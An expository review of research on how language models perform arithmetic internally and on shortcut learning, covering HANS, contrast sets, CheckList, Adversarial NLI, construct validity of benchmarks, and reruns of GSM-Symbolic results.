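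To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one operand in a problem, then put back a version of the original operand's state. Restoring the full state raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Restoring only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. So the helix preserves most of what GPT-J uses for addition. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary (5.16 compared with 6.65), which suggests that other operations also use something besides the helix.

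The helix may also cover only part of the number line. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the model's accuracy at 80.5 percent when adding numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues measured 23 percent when adding numbers up to 300. The two studies used different prompts, so the change at 100 may not explain the whole gap.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

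The neurons and the circles are closely related. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six steps around it.

The researchers showed this by copying the relevant part of the internal state between problems. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

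Most of the addition in one crucial layer depends on 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. They form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the remainder of the sum for its own period. Goodfire, a company involved in the research, works through 6 + 8 in *A Geometric Calculator*. On the circle with period 5, 6 counts as 1 and 8 counts as 3, so the sum counts as 4. On the circle with period 10, the sum also counts as 4. Both results are consistent with 14, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or by 10.

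Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead cut it only to 86 percent. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted some of its confidence to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as expected if those neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones.

This also fits the odd finding that copying the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem raised the probability of 114 as well as 14. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, and only a separate signal about size could distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that counting months never requires the model to represent hundreds.

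The method can also reveal a correct calculation behind a wrong answer. Llama often failed on long intervals, such as twenty months after October. The researchers took the model's state from months questions it had got wrong and copied it into an addition problem. The model then gave the correct sum (30 for the October example) 63 percent of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

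The evidence comes from one model, and there are signs that it uses more than the circles to compute. To steer the model's answers through the circles alone, the researchers had to amplify those signals to ten times their natural strength.

### Rough size and exact digits

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to use two parallel paths for arithmetic. One estimates the rough size of the result and the other works out its last digit, according to a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues summarised in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025). This resembles the division between rough and periodic signals in GPT-2-XL.

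Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which makes 578, and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512, which makes 773. If the groups are separate, the answer should become 573, with only the last digit changed. Swapping a group's activations this way produced the predicted answer in 51 percent of additions for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent.

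Together, the groups contained about 60 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The first experiments avoided problems that require carrying, the hardest part of column addition. When the researchers took the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, the result was more often 572 than 582. The carry did not move with the digit, so the model must handle it elsewhere.

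They also suggested how to reconcile their account with the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 is detecting a 9 in the hundreds place, and they found such a neuron in the hundreds group. A neuron that detects even results was in the units group. The check was small and informal, but the accounts overlap partly because they describe the same arithmetic properties in different terms. Nikankin and colleagues would call "the result ends in 8" a digit-pattern heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a point on the circle with period 10, and Baeumel and colleagues would call it a units digit.

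### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres?

Cues can also combine badly, as Sasaki and colleagues found when models compared quantities with units. The correct answer depends on a margin. For numerals *r*₁ and *r*₂ and unit sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂,

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂).

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the difference in numerals is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96 and the difference in units is −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. A cue based only on which numeral is larger points to 110 cm, and one based only on which unit is larger points to 1.2 m. Together, these cues can't determine which quantity is larger, because neither includes the size of the difference.

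The researchers tested how well different quantities predicted the strength of a model's preference for one answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in preferences that each predictor explains, for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close" comparisons have a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, so the longer length is less than 1.6 times the shorter.

| Predictor | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
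|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Exact differences in numeral and unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Coarse differences in numeral and unit | 0.836 | 0.749 |

The exact differences add up to the true margin, yet they predict the model's preferences hardly better than the margin does. The improvement comes from replacing each difference with a series of yes-or-no facts about whether it exceeds some threshold.

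The figure of 0.022 is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the researchers fitted a straight line to comparisons of every size. Such a line predicts almost no preference when the margin is near zero, so it would fit close comparisons badly even for a model that always answered them correctly and confidently. The figure of 0.749 is better evidence. When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger unit has the smaller numeral, and coarse facts about the units or numerals are little help in telling which length is greater. The model's preferences still followed those coarse facts, and its accuracy dropped on just these comparisons.

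Their interventions on the model's internal state support a narrower claim. The researchers calculated the expected shift in each answer by adding the exact differences in numeral and unit. A model that compared quantities perfectly could also pass this test, so the evidence that the cues are coarse comes from the predictions and the errors.

### Symbols, words and code

Llama 3 8B solved 75 percent of a set of multiplications when they were written as symbols, 97 percent when written as Python code, and 65 percent when written as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the model uses different neurons for each form or the same ones with varying success.

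The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each form and identified the shared neurons that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, keeping the 100 to 500 top-ranked neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance, even when the researchers replaced the activity of the other neurons in the later layers with an average. Performance fell rapidly when they disabled only the shared neurons, but changed little when they disabled the same number of random ones.

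Then they looked for problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying no more than about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues concluded that most failures occur because of the state of a shared mechanism, not because the model uses a different one. However, these neurons carry much of the answer by the later layers, so copying them may simply transfer the answer from one run to the other. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can use the neurons in the same way whatever the form of the problem, but it doesn't explain what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

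The neurons' labels were less consistent across the three forms than the neurons were. On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of heuristics in all three forms, although the partial overlap was well above chance. A neuron may function somewhat differently in different forms, or the labelling method may be imprecise.

A model that uses a shared mechanism for calculating can still take shortcuts when it reads a problem. The SVAMP problems of 2021 tested whether models chose the right numbers and operation from a short text. A model can add 8 and 3 correctly and still get the answer wrong because the problem called for subtraction.

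### Numbers longer than those in training

The interventions described so far used small numbers that appeared many times in the models' training data. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on addition fail on numbers longer than those in training. They also tested whether better internal information about numbers would help. They gave Llama-3.2-1B extra periodic features for each number and trained its internal states to reflect properties such as the position of each digit. The table gives percentages for a model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits.

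| Training | Probe reads last digit of sum | Sums, trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| With number features | 84.8 | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |

The extra features made the last digit of the sum much easier to read from the model's internal state, but accuracy still collapsed when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training. Barman and colleagues conclude only that better access to numerical information is not enough for the model to learn a rule that extends to longer numbers. To add longer numbers, the model must both represent them and apply the addition procedure to them, and the experiment does not separate these two abilities. The researchers also probed only numbers below 1,000, so it is unclear whether the better information was present for the long numbers on which the model failed.

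Another of their results suggests that part of the difficulty is lining up the digits. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits and marked each digit's column, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer rose from 0 to 34 percent. The markers contain no instructions for adding or carrying, so the model had learned something about addition that it could not apply to longer numbers without them.

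In a further test, they wrote the rule into the prompt, instructing the model to add the last digits and the carry, record the result, and repeat with the remaining digits, showing every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. The other 66 are fairly literal examples of right answers that did not come from the rule the model was supposed to follow. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 percent of the sums right.

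### When a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between a robust algorithm and memorisation. They contrast it with the column method that children learn, which works for numbers of any length because it repeats one small step. A neuron that detects results from 150 to 180 covers only that range, so larger results would need other neurons. The neurons are also unreliable in ways unrelated to arithmetic. For example, one that detects even operands may respond to most even numbers but not to 226. On this view, the model gets its answers from many partial regularities that happen to agree often enough, which is close to being right for the wrong reasons.

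The opposing argument is that any calculation looks like this from close up. Each gate in a pocket calculator responds only to a simple pattern in its inputs, and no single gate can add, but together they do. The parts need only determine the right answer jointly, and remainders can do that. For two numbers from 1 to 100, the remainder when their sum is divided by 100 and whether the sum exceeds 100 are enough to identify the sum exactly. There are 10,000 such pairs, and Llama 3.1 handles most of them with the help of the same 28 neurons, so it cannot just be looking up each sum. A limited range does not disqualify a method either, because an eight-digit calculator also has one.

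The parts also differ from the shortcuts that researchers found in reading tasks. Those shortcuts relied on matching words between two sentences, which does not determine whether one implies the other. The parts detect facts about the correct answer, such as whether it is even or lies between 150 and 180, and this requires doing some of the arithmetic.

Two studies of small networks trained only on arithmetic also describe calculations made of many simple parts working at once. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer network split addition into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different procedures for different positions. They identified and explained a rare kind of sum that it handled badly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, worked out the algorithm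 in an accurate six-digit adder and copied its parts into a larger network, which learned to use them for subtraction as well. These calculations are easier to call algorithms because the researchers' description covers the failures as well as the successes, which the bag of heuristics does not yet do for Llama.

Barman and colleagues raise a more general doubt, using an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. No finite list of correct sums can rule out every such alternative, just as a test without decimals cannot distinguish comparing values from counting digits. But the same is true of a person's past sums, so the argument alone does not show that models lack a rule that people have.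 Kripke's own answer was that a community corrects people who answer differently, and Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark is only a fixed record of such judgements. Their case against the models rests mainly on the collapse in performance with longer numbers.

The experiments suggest that the model calculates sums of small numbers by combining heuristics, though imperfectly and within a limited range. "Wrong reasons" better describes the comparisons between units. When two quantities are far apart, a coarse cue about numerals or units usually points to the larger one, but the models' preferences still follow such cues when the quantities are too close for the cues to help.

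## How test design changed after 2019

Tests built to expose shortcuts are older than HANS. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to the paragraphs of a reading-comprehension test, and models' scores fell sharply. The same year, a workshop set "builders" of language systems against "breakers", who tried to make those systems fail. In 2018 Naik and colleagues published stress tests covering numbers, word overlap, negation, antonyms, spelling errors and sentence length.

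Four more proposals appeared between October 2019 and May 2020. Adversarial NLI and an essay by Tal Linzen both cite HANS in arguing for better tests. Contrast sets and CheckList have much in common with HANS, but the papers that introduced them do not cite it, so we can only guess whether it influenced them. None of the four discusses the numeracy study by Wallace and colleagues, although Wallace and two of his co-authors, Sameer Singh and Matt Gardner, also worked on contrast sets.

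### Small edits that change the answer

The changes that Wallace and colleagues made to DROP's numbers could not catch a model that ignored the numbers. Contrast sets avoid this problem because their small edits usually change the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". The model has to work out which event came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events but leaves the other words in place. A model that relied on those words would give the old answer, which is now wrong.

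Let *x* be the original example and *d*(*x*, *x*′) a measure of how far an edited version *x*′ differs from it. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is a sample of edited examples, with their correct answers *y*′, for which *d*(*x*, *x*′) is below some small limit. A model is consistent on the set if its answer *ŷ* is right every time:

*ŷ*(*x*′) = *y*′ for every (*x*′, *y*′) in *C*(*x*).

To be scored as consistent in the published results, a model must also answer the original example correctly. Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge which edits were small and did not calculate the distance *d*.

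"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) introduced contrast sets for ten datasets, including DROP. The researchers had noticed patterns in the DROP questions written by crowd workers. The most common answer to "How many" questions was 2, and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the paragraph. The researchers wrote 947 edited questions by adding reasoning steps, reversing the meaning (for example, by changing "shortest" to "longest") or changing the order of events. MTMSN, a DROP model based on BERT, scored 79.9 F1 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions, the largest decline on any of the ten datasets. It answered every question correctly in 39.0 percent of the 623 sets.

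In a sample of 100 edited questions, MTMSN scored 67.5 F1 where the edit added reasoning steps, 53.2 where it reversed the meaning, and 47.3 where it changed the order of events. Extra steps make a question harder, which could explain some of the drop, but MTMSN scored highest on those questions. Reordering events doesn't make a question harder for someone who reads the dates, but a model that relies on the paragraph being in chronological order can fail. The low score on reordered events is therefore a sign of a shortcut, although only 25 of the sampled questions had this edit.

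The consistency score adds less information to the F1 scores than it seems to. Each set contains the original question and an average of about 1.5 edited ones. If F1 were the chance of a right answer and errors were independent, MTMSN would be consistent on about 0.799 × 0.542^1.5, or 32 percent, of the sets, which is not far from its actual score of 39.0.

Three annotators spent about 16 hours on the DROP questions. For most of the datasets, creating 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours, but edits to grammatical analyses took 10 to 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues recommended that dataset creators write contrast sets before release, without using a model to choose the examples.

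A model that fails a contrast set has a rule that is wrong near that example, but a model can pass with a wrong rule because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. The researchers also tested people on four of the datasets, not including DROP, to check that the edits had not simply made the examples harder. People's scores fell by at most 6.8 points.

### Testing one ability at a time

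In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that borrows from software engineering, where developers test what a program does without looking at its code. CheckList gives users a list of abilities to consider, such as handling negation or telling who did what to whom, and three ways to test each one. They tried it on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The failure rates below are for Google's service.

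- Minimum functionality: simple examples with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food" (76.4 percent failed).
- Invariance: a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one place name with another (20.8 percent failed).
- Directional expectation: a change that should not push the answer the wrong way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make it more positive (34.6 percent failed).

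Like HANS, CheckList can generate many examples from a template. It cites the 2018 stress tests and notes that such test sets often focus on difficult cases, whereas CheckList also includes cases that should be easy.

Some of CheckList's tests closely resemble the subject-object swaps in HANS. They use Quora Question Pairs, a task in which a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. RoBERTa scored 91.3 percent on the ordinary test, better than people do, but failed almost all of these simple pairs.

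| Pair of questions | Same question? | RoBERTa wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Yes | 98.6 |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | No | 100 |
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Yes | 100 |
| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | No | 100 |

The first three rows suggest that RoBERTa used a shortcut, treating two questions as the same if the names were in the same order. The last row contradicts this, because RoBERTa also matched those questions when the names were swapped. The tests show that RoBERTa did not reliably track who did what to whom, but they don't identify the rule it used instead.

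CheckList takes little time to use. Ribeiro and colleagues held a five-hour session with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model that the company already tested extensively. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. Those who had the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

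The method can still miss failures that testers do not think to look for, and a pass may mean little. The commercial services passed a simple fairness test because they rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that this showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### People trying to fool a model

Another approach is to have people search for a model's weaknesses by trial and error. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) cites HANS among the evidence that models exploit statistical patterns instead of learning meaning. It credits earlier work for the method, including the contest between builders and breakers.

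To build the Adversarial NLI dataset, researchers gave each crowd worker a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other workers then checked the successful examples. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data. The model was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the second and third.

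One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". A worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and RoBERTa labeled it "entailment". Most of those words are in the passage, so a model that matched words would make the same mistake. Workers also found that models handled numbers poorly. In samples of 500 examples per round, 38 percent from the first round and 32 percent from the second depended on numerical or quantitative reasoning, often about dates and ages.

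This takes more work than CheckList. Each verified example took an average of 5.7 tries and nearly five minutes, plus checking time. The dataset has about 169,000 examples, although the researchers did not verify all the training examples.

The process used to collect Adversarial NLI removed the cues that help a model guess the label from the hypothesis alone in older datasets. A hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29 and 33 percent on the three new test sets, no better than guessing among three labels. But when its training included Adversarial NLI, it scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 percent, so the workers had evidently left new cues. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa scored only slightly higher when it also saw the passage, at 48.9 and 44.4 percent. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that the examples were very hard, which could be true even if they also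 contained new cues.

Training on the new data also raised RoBERTa's score on the 2018 numerical stress test from 62.1 to 80.6 percent. This gain is weak evidence of numeracy, because simple rules about wording can score as well on that test.

### When one model chooses the test for another

A test built from examples that one model gets wrong can distort comparisons with other models. For example, two models may each be right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first would score 0 percent and the second 90 percent.

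Adversarial NLI contains a milder case. RoBERTa beat BERT on MNLI by about 91 to 86 percent. But on the second-round test, which workers had written to fool RoBERTa, the version of RoBERTa trained for that round scored 19.3 percent, while BERT, which had also trained on the first-round examples, scored 32.6. BERT did about as well as guessing, so its higher score doesn't show more ability on these examples. RoBERTa scored below chance because the workers had kept the examples it got wrong.

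In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models on examples selected by an automatic filter. The filter trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the whole MNLI validation set. On the examples that remained after filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45 percent.

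The models' ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and nearly every model ranked lower when the filter used a version of itself. Human annotators also agreed least on the examples that survived filtering, so some may have been ambiguous or mislabeled. Phang and colleagues found similar signs in Adversarial NLI, but considered the evidence weaker because so few datasets of this kind existed.

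In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) cited HANS and CheckList as evidence that high-scoring models can fail simple tests of the relevant skills, but they argued against making datasets built from one model's failures the main measure of progress. Such a dataset omits whatever that model already does well, so a new model could lack those skills without scoring lower. Developers could then reach the top of a ranking with a model that makes different errors but just as many of them.

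They preferred ordinary test sets with better design, more reliable labels and enough examples to detect small improvements. Adversarial collection is appealing partly because it keeps a test hard, and a hard test needs fewer examples to detect an improvement. A few thousand examples are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 percent accuracy, but detecting one from 98 to 98.1 takes about a hundred times as many.

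A single score on an adversarial test also doesn't show which kinds of examples a model gets wrong. To address this in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) hand-labeled the development examples by the type of inference each one requires.

### Linzen's proposal

Linzen, who helped create HANS, objected to the whole procedure that had produced BERT's high scores. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020), he described it as pre-training on any amount of text, fine-tuning on a task, and testing on examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. This procedure rewards accidental patterns in the data and does not account for how much text a model needs. By his estimate, T5, the highest-scoring model on a leading benchmark at the time, had trained on about 130 billion words,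 while a person hears or reads fewer than 100 million before adulthood.

He proposed a second ranking, the Generalization Leaderboard, to reward models that learn from as little data as people do and generalise in the same way. Experts would write its tests as sets of controlled examples showing how a system ought to perform the task. Models would learn the task from separate data, so they could not pick up the quirks of the test. Developers would pre-train their models on the same moderately sized collections of text, some with fewer than 100 million words, and report results for each language and grammatical phenomenon.

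Linzen distinguished his proposed tests from adversarial testing, which usually starts from a particular model's weaknesses. His tests would define the desired behaviour without reference to any model, as HANS does, so they should not favour one model over another in the way Phang and colleagues observed.

The main drawbacks are the time it takes experts and the need to pre-train every model again on the standard texts. Bowman and Dahl also objected that expert-written examples tend to cover the phenomena researchers already study. They thought such examples were useful for diagnosing particular failures but unsuitable as the main goal for a field.

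A model can also be human-like without being correct. Crowd workers got almost a quarter of their HANS examples wrong, and a model that judged sentences exactly as they did would make the same mistakes.

### What guidance asks for now

Standard advice now includes altering a test question to see whether a model still gets it right. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the extent to which a score is evidence of the ability a benchmark claims to measure. In their checklist, they advise designers to include variations that models are known to be sensitive to, and to check whether errors come from something other than the intended ability.

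They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that only reuses AIME problems would not predict how a model does with larger numbers. Wallace and colleagues raised much the same concern about the limited range of numbers in DROP, though the similarity doesn't show that one led to the other.

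Benchmark papers often fall short of this advice. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4 percent of the papers they reviewed gave any evidence that their test was valid, 32.4 percent compared models with people, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Their main results do not report how many benchmarks check for shortcuts. The 53.4 percent figure cannot be used for this, because a paper could qualify just by explaining that its tasks come from real work.

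*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026), a much larger survey, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks between January 2022 and August 2026. In the first eight months of 2026, 95.0 percent used a fixed collection of questions, tasks or starting points, almost the same share as two years earlier. Only 7.5 percent generated new questions at the time of testing, up from 6.7 percent. Even new questions can contain the old shortcut if the same method generates them. Wang had no category for contrast sets or other altered examples, so it is still not known how many dataset authors followed the recommendation of Gardner and colleagues.

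Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, cite CheckList when explaining why researchers assess reasoning by examining what models do on carefully designed tasks. They also treat answers that change under minor variations of a question as a class of failure distinct from being unable to do a task.

Testing models without fine-tuning them on the benchmark, as Linzen proposed, is now common too, but his essay may have little to do with this. People use large language models for many tasks without training them separately for each one, so it is natural to test them the same way.

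Some newer checks do not require researchers to guess a shortcut in advance. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should be more similar to each other than to rankings from a benchmark of something else. But rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, were often as closely correlated as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability. One widely reported measure of social bias, accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

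The method comes from psychology, not from the work on HANS. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed it in 1959. It also has a different weakness, because two abilities that improve together from one model to the next will produce similar rankings even if both benchmarks are valid. A high correlation is therefore a reason to examine the questions, not proof of a fault. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool for this that finds the test questions relevant to a particular use, so people can see what a benchmark covers.

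*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review, conducted under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that identified nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including failures of construct validity.

Barman and colleagues extend their argument about finite lists of sums to altered examples, and suggest testing the parts of a task separately. Using 214 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they asked models to write a general function for each problem and then apply it to the numbers in a new version. Unlike an ordinary score, this test distinguishes a model that misunderstands the problem, and so writes the wrong function, from one that writes the right function but applies it incorrectly.

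## What newer models score, and how the old results are cited

BERT labeled only 12 percent of the non-entailed pairs in HANS correctly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, averaged 84.5 percent across the same three groups of pairs. Other models of that period still made the same mistakes as BERT.

### Large language models on HANS

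Yuan and colleagues tested eight language models on 3,000 pairs from each group in HANS. They did not fine-tune the models for the task, and for each pair gave them only an instruction and the two sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, with BERT's 2019 scores for comparison.

| Model | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
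|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.9 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0 | 99.7 | 95.9 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |

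GPT-4 rejected every invalid hypothesis in the lexical overlap group, which includes the subject-object swaps that BERT always got wrong. In the other two groups, it still labelled a fifth to a quarter of the invalid hypotheses "entailment". Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, did about as badly as BERT on those two groups.

The results table is more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that large language models "consistently favor predicting entailment" on these pairs. Mistral-7B favored non-entailment in all three groups, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did better on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs than on the entailed ones. The prompt printed in the paper offers three labels, so a model guessing evenly would be right on a third of the entailed pairs and two thirds of the non-entailed pairs. Mistral-7B's constituent scores are not far above those rates.

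Adding three worked examples from MNLI to the prompt made some models lean much more strongly toward answering "entailment". Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 40.7 to 3.6 percent on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and rose to 100 percent on the entailed ones. It wasn't answering "entailment" to everything, because it still got 57.8 percent of ordinary MNLI pairs right. The three labels were equally common in those pairs, so always answering "entailment" would have scored about 33 percent. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed on the lexical overlap and subsequence pairs and improved on the non-entailed constituent pairs.

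Asking Llama 2 13B to reason step by step changed which label it preferred but did not make it better at telling entailed constituent pairs from non-entailed ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that it gained 40.9 points on the non-entailed pairs. But it lost 42 points on the entailed pairs, so its average over the two labels stayed at about 48 percent.

The models' written reasoning sometimes reads like a description of the heuristic. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that saying the professor recommended them "simply restates the same idea", and called the two sentences "syntactically identical". A model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer, but this one is consistent with the error.

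A second 2024 study, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues), found that examples in the prompt help. It tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, on five NLI datasets, including HANS. Most did poorly without examples and much better with one, but improved little beyond about ten. The two studies may disagree because of where the examples came from. Madaan and colleagues seem to have drawn them from each dataset's own data, so a HANS prompt could contain a pair that contradicts the heuristics, while an MNLI example would rarely do so.

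They found almost no text from HANS in the training data of two models they trained, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain good scores. But they report only overall accuracy on HANS, not accuracy for each label. They also note that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported an NLI score. Apart from BERT, the models in the table date from 2023, so we can't tell from their scores whether the lean persists in the much stronger models of 2026.

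### School problems with new numbers

In work on numbers, researchers have more often rebuilt benchmarks than rerun old ones. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had been public for years by 2024, so its questions may have been in models' training data. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The steps to the answer stay the same, so a model that solves the original by working through those steps should also solve the variants.

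A related test, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that includes a number but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about counting apples might mention that five of them were small. Ni's (2026) survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports that such additions lowered some models' performance by up to 65 percent. SVAMP had used irrelevant numbers for the same purpose in 2021.

Changing names and numbers alone caused smaller drops. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran the comparison for fifteen open models and did not confirm some of these drops. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

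| Model | Originals, as first reported | Variants, as first reported | Originals, rerun | Variants, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| gemma-7b-it | 33.0 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 48.0 | 41.1 | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| gemma-2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.6 |

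The largest drop in the first report, 24 points for gemma-7b, disappeared in the rerun. It may have been a clerical error, because the first report listed the same score and margin of variation on the variants for gemma-7b as for gemma-7b-it, the version trained to follow instructions. In the rerun, the two models' scores were 25 points apart.

Small drops are hard to interpret because the score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, its score on *n* questions has a standard deviation of

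√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, that is 5 percentage points. Chance could easily explain Mistral's first reported drop of 7 points, but not Phi-2's drop of 20 points in the rerun, because Phi-2's score varied by only about 3.4 points between sets of variants.

All fifteen models did worse on the variants in both reports, by an average of 7.7 points in the first and 5.4 in the rerun. Because every model answered the same 100 original questions, the fifteen drops are weaker evidence than fifteen independent results would be. If the originals were slightly easier than their variants, perhaps because the numbers were smaller, every model would tend to drop. A real drop is therefore consistent with a model having memorised the originals but doesn't prove it.

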